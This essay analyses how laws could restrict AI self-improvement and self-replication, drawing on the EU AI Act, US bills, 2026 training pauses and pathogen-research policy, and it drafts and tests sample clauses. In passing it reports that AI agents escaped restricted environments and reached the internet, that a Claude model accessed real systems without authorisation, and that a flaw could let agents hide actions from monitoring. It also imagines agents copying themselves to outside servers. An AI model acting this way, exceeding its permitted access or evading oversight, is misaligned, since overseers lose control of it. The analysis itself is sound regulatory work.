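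A regulator can act faster if the statute lets it issue orders itself. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the new department could order companies to disconnect dangerous systems from the internet, modify them or make them inoperative. Suspending a model should normally come before destroying its weights, because officials can reverse a suspension and the model remains available as evidence. Destroying the weights also leaves the training code and the staff's knowledge intact, so a company could build the model again if nothing else prevented it.

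### What the EU can do

Unlike the powers in the US bills, the EU's are already in force, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024's rules for general-purpose models. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task. The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, so the notice may arrive before training ends. The developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

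The Commission can demand documents and carry out its own evaluations. If it finds a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model's availability on the EU market, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

None of this bans self-improvement or self-replication, and neither is on the Act's list of prohibited practices. A recital, an explanatory passage that is not itself binding, does mention models that copy themselves or train other models as a source of systemic risk. The Commission could rely on the recital when asking a developer to assess and reduce those risks.

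The Act is weakest on internal use. If a company in California uses an unreleased model only to build its successor, it might not count as having placed that model on the EU market. If it also sells the model in Europe, the Commission can stop those sales, but the research in California can continue. The threat of losing European customers may still persuade a company to change how it develops its models, but the company could decide that the research is worth more than the sales.

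### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped parts of their work in 2026, so there is some evidence of what an order to stop would involve. The table combines accounts from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's August post, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

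| Company and time | What stopped | How long | What set it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | Changes to the environments in which models do RL | About a month | Faulty environments arriving faster than staff could check them, and training errors |
| OpenAI, summer | RL on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability |
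| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned RL run | More than two weeks | The same |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | Claude's unauthorised access to real systems |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model that reached the internet through a configuration error |

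These pauses were partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during OpenAI's August pause. Staff used Anthropic's April freeze to test and repair the environments, and flagged more than 10% of those in production use. Neither company's account indicates that it stopped using AI for research altogether. A statute that orders a company to "pause training" should therefore list what has to stop, including any AI-run research that could go into the next model.

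Much of the work during the pauses was engineering. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the tasks one by one to decide which could resume. It also strengthened isolation and monitoring, and estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the model use being monitored. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely security breach is false. Anthropic told Axios that its pauses were meant to give it time for similar work.

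Most of the triggers were things that models had done. But problems with its training environments prompted Anthropic's April freeze, and OpenAI's summer pauses were partly a response to what Astra, then unreleased, might be able to do. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" a critical level of hacking ability, and according to Axios it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI was therefore willing to act on an uncertain finding about capability, before release and before any incident involving that model. Self-improvement did not trigger any of the pauses, though OpenAI wrote that rapid progress in its internal research had made the work more urgent.

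OpenAI's September pause shows that its judgement about when to resume training was unreliable. The company restarted its largest run on 28 August, after introducing new safeguards, and had to stop training again about three weeks later. During the second pause, its test agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. In October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A law could require an outside evaluator to confirm the repairs before training restarts.

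The pauses are good evidence that a large developer can stop part of its training for a few weeks and recover, but weak evidence about a ban that lasts for years. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not quantify the delays. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, excluding the value of lost research time.

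### Anthropic's dropped commitment

Anthropic's original 2023 policy set capability levels and the protections that each required. The company pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge.

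Anthropic's reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic offers to follow those recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

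The argument has some force, but it means the commitment was least dependable under competitive pressure, when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It could also rewrite the policy whenever it liked, and it lists three further versions by the end of May. A company can't amend a statute itself, although it can lobby for an amendment.

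The change matters for self-improvement because Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for acceleration. The measures planned in the February version for its own acceleration threshold are better security, comprehensive logging of AI development, systematic alignment assessments and outside review. They do not include a pause.

Anthropic was no longer obliged to pause after dropping the pledge, but it did pause some training that summer, months later, so a company may still stop voluntarily when it sees a reason. In its August post, Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, likewise said the whole field would have to coordinate on shared safety standards, but OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

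### The case against early bans

An early ban delays useful research along with dangerous research. AI that helps design its successors may also help find drugs or repair software, and the people a cancelled project would have helped can't identify themselves and complain. Supporters can answer that a narrow ban would leave existing models and most applications alone. That answer is fairly strong for a rule about who approves the training method of the next large model, but much weaker for a ban on any system that "could lead to" superintelligence.

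A ban could also slow the safety research that would make later systems safe enough to allow, because the behaviour of advanced models is difficult to study without access to them. The usual reply is that a ban can exempt safety work, and the 2026 pauses suggest that this is practical. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved research into its more secure environments.

Development may move abroad. Anthropic's argument about a lone company also applies to a lone country, since foreign developers with weaker protections could take the lead. This is probably the most serious objection to a long national ban, but it is weaker against a short one. If a country's laboratories are six months ahead, a three-month halt narrows their lead, while a three-year ban would probably end it. Large data centres are hard to move, so a limit on computing power would be harder to escape than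 a ban on research that a few people could do on laptops.

The more complete reply is an international agreement. Miotti's treaty would bind governments directly, and the Sanders and Casar bill calls for agreements to prevent superintelligence from being developed elsewhere. Tom's Guide notes that this could be one of the bill's biggest challenges, given the Trump administration's emphasis on American competitiveness. A legislature that can't wait for a treaty could make the strictest parts of its ban depend on other countries adopting similar rules, but every country might then wait for the others.

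Critics can also point out that danger may build up during a ban. If chips become cheaper and researchers find better methods while large training runs are illegal, the first run after the ban ends could produce a much bigger jump in ability than developers would otherwise have made. A regulator could reduce this risk by gradually raising the limit on the size of training runs and testing models at each step.

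A temporary ban may become permanent because nobody can satisfy the condition for ending it. Miotti's draft would allow an international agency to lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. People who can't experiment with such systems may struggle to produce that evidence. An expiry date would force legislators to vote again, perhaps after two years, on whether the original reasons still held. But a divided legislature might let a necessary ban lapse, so the statute could leave a basic licensing requirement in force after the stricter ban expires.

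## Combining the three and trying the clauses on cases

A statute that keeps a basic licence in force after a stricter ban expires already contains two rules with different triggers. A drafter can go further and use each form of wording for a different purpose.

### A different job for each trigger

An activity rule suits the general prohibition or licence, because a developer knows what it is about to do and can apply beforehand. A finding about capability suits stricter duties, such as tighter security, because a mistaken finding then costs the company money without putting it out of business. An observed event suits an emergency stop, because once a copy is running on somebody else's server, nobody needs to wait for experts to agree on what the system might do.

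The alternative is to attach all the triggers to the same penalty, in which case the ban's coverage depends heavily on whether the drafter joins them with "or" or "and". Suppose each of three triggers covers 60% of dangerous projects and 10% of harmless ones, with independent errors. A ban on projects that meet at least one trigger covers 94% of the dangerous projects, but also 27% of the harmless ones. A ban on projects that meet all three covers almost no harmless projects, but only 22% of the dangerous ones.

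S. 5493 joins its six traits with "or", so any one of them makes a system illegal. Sherman's House amendment does the same, and its definition lists hacking and "recursively self-improving AI" alongside indicators of self-awareness, for which there is no agreed test. If each trigger has a different consequence, the drafter can include a loose one, because a harmless project that meets only the loosest trigger would only have to apply for a licence and would not be committing a crime.

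There is still a good case for a single simple trigger, such as a limit on the size of training runs. Inspectors and companies would have only one number to check. Three triggers need three definitions, and lawyers can dispute each one. A new agency with 50 staff would probably enforce the single trigger better, even though it is less refined.

However, a size limit does not cover an agent that copies itself, because copying a finished model requires no training. A legislature worried mainly about self-improvement at a few large laboratories might reasonably accept this gap, but one that also wants to prevent replication needs at least a second rule.

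### How pathogen policy joins an activity to its likely result

A rule on developer activities covers a lot of ordinary work unless it ties the activity to a danger. US policy on pathogen research does this by considering what results experts expect from the research. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* traces these policies to publications in 2012 about experiments that made a highly virulent pathogen easier to transmit.

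The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (May 2024) had three conditions for its stricter category. The research had to involve, or be likely to create, a pathogen that could probably spread widely and cause serious disease in people. A listed outcome, such as easier spread between people, had to occur or be "reasonably anticipated". Finally, the institution or the funding agency had to judge that the work would probably lead to an enhanced or revived pathogen that might pose a significant threat.

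An outcome is reasonably anticipated if people with the relevant expertise would generally expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood". They don't have to be confident of it, but an outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count. Under this test, nobody has to prove a finished ability by first making the new virus and then showing that it spreads easily. If a dangerous result came as a surprise, the lead researcher had to stop and notify the institution and the funding agency.

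The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* reports that the policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025 and that institutions had prepared for it. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), to revise or replace the policy. The order uses different wording from the policy, and the replacement, the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), changed the wording again.

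| Document | Link between the research and the outcome | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| US Government policy, May 2024 | "reasonably anticipated to result, or does result" | Review, and an approved plan to reduce the risk |
| White House order, May 2025 | "seek or achieve" | Suspension of federal funding |
| US Government policy, July 2026, prohibited research | "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" | No federal funding |
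| US Government policy, July 2026, potentially dangerous research | "could potentially result" | Funding possible after independent review |

The wording of the 2025 order doesn't cover careless researchers. Someone who passes a virus through a series of animals to study its symptoms may not be trying to make it spread more easily, and hasn't done so until it happens, however likely it was. The July 2026 policy covers such cases with the phrase "substantial risk", but doesn't define it. The policy also takes the 2024 definition of "reasonably anticipated", almost word for word, and uses it to define "has the potential". As a result, one passage requires researchers to stop work that "has the potential to meet the definition of potential" dangerous research. Because "potential" applies twice, it is unclear how unlikely a result must be to fall outside this wording.

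The 2026 policy, summarised by the law firm Jones Day (2026), is the current one. Agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions, and the 2025 suspension continues until they have done so and set up the reviews. The policy controls federal money and does not make any research a crime. Companies that take no federal funding are only encouraged to follow it, and according to the policy, stopping everyone would require legislation.

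### Whose anticipation counts

Under the 2026 policy, the lead researcher first decides whether a project meets the definitions and attests to that decision in writing. An official at the institution certifies the application, and the funding agency checks it. A new independent body reviews the potentially dangerous projects and may audit up to a quarter of the attestations that a project is harmless. The standard is objective in principle, because it depends on what experts would expect, but the lead researcher's opinion usually determines whether any other expert looks closely.

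Wain-Hobson approves of judging grey areas case by case in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, because no list could cover everything biologists might do. Other scientists quoted in Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) complain that researchers can't easily tell beforehand whether an experiment breaks the rules. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and they remain suspended.

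The question is harder for AI because many of the people best placed to anticipate a result work for the companies that want to run the experiment. Specialists may also disagree widely. Suppose five of them put the chance that a planned training run will produce an AI that is much better at AI research at 0.5%, 2%, 4%, 10% and 40%. Four anticipate the result if "non-trivial" means a chance of at least 1%, but only two do if it means at least 5%. A statute should therefore set the percentage, specify who sits on the panel, and give the panel access to the developer's unpublished results.

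The panel should also consider the whole research programme. A single run with a 2% chance of a dangerous result may look acceptable, but 50 independent runs with that chance have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

A standard this loose is easier to defend because the usual penalty for breaking the pathogen policy is losing federal money for up to five years, rather than prison. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* adds that a false certification could expose an institution to a claim under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government. The government could put similar conditions in its contracts with AI companies, but they would bind only companies that wanted its business.

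### Two combined clauses

The two clauses below are illustrations, and no legislature has proposed them. The one for self-improvement uses the pathogen device in its licensing rule:

> "(1) No person may begin a training run above [size] without a licence if an AI system chose the training method or the experiments behind it, and the run is reasonably anticipated to produce a system more capable of AI research.
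>
> (2) If the regulator finds that an AI system can complete [listed research projects] within the statutory test budget, its operator must isolate the system, keep records of its work and admit outside evaluators.
>
> (3) If an AI system starts or alters a training run above [size] without a named person's prior approval, its operator must stop the run, report the event within 24 hours of learning of it and resume only with the regulator's permission."

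"Begin a training run" refers to an act that has a specific date and happens before the successor exists. "Chose" distinguishes making a decision from typing it in. If an AI suggests three methods and an engineer picks one after studying the evidence, the engineer chose, but if she approves the top suggestion unread, the AI chose. The statute's definitions should make that explicit. The phrase about a reasonably anticipated result excludes, for example, a large run to train a speech-recognition model.

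The word "finds" in the second paragraph means that the stricter duties start when the regulator makes a finding, not when the ability first exists, so nobody can break this rule without knowing it.

The third paragraph needs an event with a clear date. Self-improvement involves few such events, but a large training run that nobody approved is one. The word "alters" covers an agent that changes the training data halfway through a run that people started. The 24-hour limit comes from the 2026 pathogen policy, under which a researcher who may have strayed into prohibited work must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within a day.

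The clause for replication could read:

> "(1) No person shall, without a licence, allow an AI agent to obtain its own model weights together with the computing power and credentials to start a copy, unless a person must approve each copy, or the agent is in a sealed test that no copy is reasonably expected to leave.
>
> (2) If the regulator finds that an AI system can, within the statutory test budget, start a working copy of itself on a machine nobody gave it access to, the system's operator shall keep the weights out of the system's reach and admit inspectors.
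>
> (3) If an AI agent starts a copy of itself on a machine that no person made available for the purpose, anyone who controls the agent or the copy shall, on learning of it, suspend what they control, preserve the evidence and report within 24 hours."

The phrase "together with" limits the rule to agents that could get all three ingredients. The test exception applies only if specialists would not expect a copy to escape, so a badly isolated test doesn't qualify. "Working copy" should be defined as the Fudan team defines it.

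"Anyone who controls the agent or the copy" includes the cloud provider hosting the copy, and "on learning of it" protects a provider that did not know. "The agent" means the one that made the copy, not every other agent running on the same model. If it meant all of them, one escape could force the shutdown of a service with millions of customers. That might sometimes be necessary, but the regulator should have to order it separately.

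For both clauses, breaking the licensing rule should normally lead to a civil penalty, because "reasonably anticipated" is too uncertain a standard to justify prison. Criminal penalties fit better where someone knows the emergency duty applies and ignores it.

### Six cases

The first sample clause forbids a developer to operate a system that "is capable of" creating a copy of itself or a more capable successor. The second forbids operating a system that "has created" either one without approval. The third forbids a developer to "use" a system to create either one. The table applies these clauses to six cases in which nobody has a licence.

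| Case | Capability specimen | Behaviour specimen | Activity specimen | Combined clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer-service model could copy itself, but no test has found this | Breach that nobody can prove | No breach | No breach | No duty yet |
| A model copies itself in a sealed test because a tester told it to | Breach | No breach | Breach, if the tester counts as a developer | No breach; stricter duties possible |
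| An agent copies itself to an outside server unasked | Breach, even before the copying | Breach if the developer keeps operating it | No breach | Emergency stop; licence breach if the operator left the means within reach |
| Staff choose the experiments and review every change that AI writes | Depends on what the AI could do alone | No breach | Breach, if the successor is more capable | No licence needed |
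| Agents choose and run the experiments for the successor | Depends on whether they could do the rest alone | No breach, if a manager approved the project | Breach once a more capable successor exists | Licence needed before a large training run |
| A third party turns an openly released model into a replicating agent | Breach by the third party, if they count as a developer, and perhaps by the original developer | No breach, because the third party approved the copying | Breach by the third party, if they count as a developer | Licence breach by the third party; emergency stop if copies reach machines that nobody provided |

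The capability specimen makes it illegal to operate the customer-service model, while the combined clauses impose nothing on it. This gives up little, because nobody could have enforced the specimen, and the licensing rule would apply if the company later connected the model to its own weights and a cloud account. The remaining risk is that the model gains access to both in a way the company could not have prevented.

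Under the combined clause, the consequence of the sealed test depends on how hard the test was. If the tester supplied the login details, as the Fudan team did, the model has not shown that it can reach a machine that nobody gave it access to, so the stricter duties don't apply. If the model had to break into the second machine, they probably do. A regulator might also want some duties to apply after the easier test, and could add them by regulation.

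Supporters of a ban fear the escaped agent most, but the activity specimen doesn't cover it, because the developer didn't use the system to make a copy. The behaviour specimen doesn't cover the copy, so a developer can comply by switching off only the original agent. The combined clause also requires the host of the copy to suspend it. This duty has no effect if nobody can find the host, so the ban has to rely mostly on the licensing rule.

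The laboratory whose staff review everything is probably the most careful in the table, yet it breaks the activity specimen, which forbids using AI to create a better successor and makes no exception for reviewed work. Reviews also make no difference under the capability specimen, because it depends on what the model could do without people. A careful laboratory and a reckless one that operate the same model are therefore in the same legal position. Under the combined clause, the careful laboratory needs no licence because its staff choose the experiments and the training method. It would need one if agents made those choices, even if staff reviewed every line of code.

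The behaviour specimen may not apply even where agents choose and run the experiments, because one manager's approval of the project could cover months of work that no person examined. Under the activity specimen, the company can't know whether it has broken the law until it has tested the successor. The combined clause depends instead on what specialists expected, so the company can find out whether it needs a licence before it starts. But a run that everyone expected to fail needs no licence, even if it produces an excellent AI researcher, and the drafter has to rely on a later test to find that ability.

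The openly released model shows a problem with the word "developer". A hobbyist who adds software to a downloaded model may not count as a developer, in which case no specimen covers them. The capability specimen could instead cover the original developer, if it still operates the same model, because the hobbyist's software has shown what the model can do. The combined clauses bind any "person", so the hobbyist needs a licence, but they place no duty on the original developer for having released the weights. Publishing the weights lets agents obtain one of the three ingredients, and other people supply the other two, computing power and credentials. A legislature that wants to restrict the release itself would need another clause that applies before the release.

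### Duties that overlap and gaps between them

A single escape could trigger every part of the replication clause at once, requiring the company to apply for a licence, move the weights, admit inspectors, suspend the agent and report. If Congress also passed the AI Kill Switch Act, the company might have to send a second report to a different department within 15 days. Pathogen research already has this problem of overlapping rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* describes overlapping policies, some binding and some advisory, some limited to listed pathogens and some to federally funded research.

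Under the 2024 pathogen policy, research that met the definitions of both its categories counted as the stricter one, and researchers added relevant precautions from the other. An AI statute could adopt the same rule and let one report satisfy every duty to report. But applying the stricter duty doesn't help when two duties conflict. According to the sponsors' release in Orlando Advocate, the new department under S. 5493 would supervise the destruction of superintelligence, while an emergency clause might require the company to preserve the same weights as evidence. The statute needs an order of priority that puts destruction last.

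Gaps are harder to notice than overlaps, because a drafter may leave one trigger narrow, believing that another covers the rest. For example, an agent might improve by rewriting its own scaffolding. This involves no training run, so the first and third paragraphs of the self-improvement clause don't apply. If nobody has tested the agent since it started, the second doesn't apply either. Automatically retesting an agent whenever it changes its own software would narrow this gap.

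A rule on making something can also fail to cover designing it. The 2026 pathogen policy generally permits researchers to design a dangerous organism on a computer, and applies once a proposal includes plans to create it. Similarly, a laboratory could let its agents invent a training method, then sell it abroad without starting a large run itself. To prevent this, the licensing rule would have to cover transferring the method as well as using it, which would raise the free-speech difficulties that come with any limit on sharing research.

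Delay has the same effect as a gap. The 2026 policy gives its independent reviewers a target of 90 days. If an AI regulator took that long to make a formal finding after a worrying test result, the developer could use the model freely for three months. Temporary duties should therefore begin with the test result and lapse if the regulator doesn't confirm it.

### When the testing exception swallows the rule

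The most direct way to test whether a model can do AI research is to have it do some, so an exempt test can produce what the ban is meant to control. A laboratory could run 2,000 automated experiments as an "evaluation" and use the ten best methods in its next model. This is also relabelling, but it is harder to expose because the evaluation would be genuine. The self-improvement clause above therefore has no testing exception. Small experiments don't need one because the clause doesn't cover them. If an AI system's experiments determine how a large run works, the developer may need a licence, whatever it called the experiments.

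Replication tests need an exception, and the pathogen rules suggest how to limit it. The 2024 policy normally left antiviral research out of its stricter category, but the guidance reproduced by Texas Tech University limits that exclusion to work where nobody reasonably anticipates that drug-resistant strains will become enhanced pandemic pathogens. The sealed-test exception in the replication clause likewise stops where the danger starts. The emergency stop has no exception for tests, so a company whose test agent gets out has to suspend the agent, even if the test was well designed and everyone acted in good faith.

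Emergency exceptions carry a similar risk. Under the 2024 policy, a department head could exempt all research on a particular pathogen from oversight for 180 days during an emergency, and renew the exemption as needed, with no stated limit. A government with such a power under an AI statute could keep renewing an exemption until the statute had little effect, particularly if it believed that a rival country was ahead. The 2026 policy instead offers a faster review, which the independent body should complete within 30 days. That is slow for a real emergency, but someone outside the laboratory still reviews each project.
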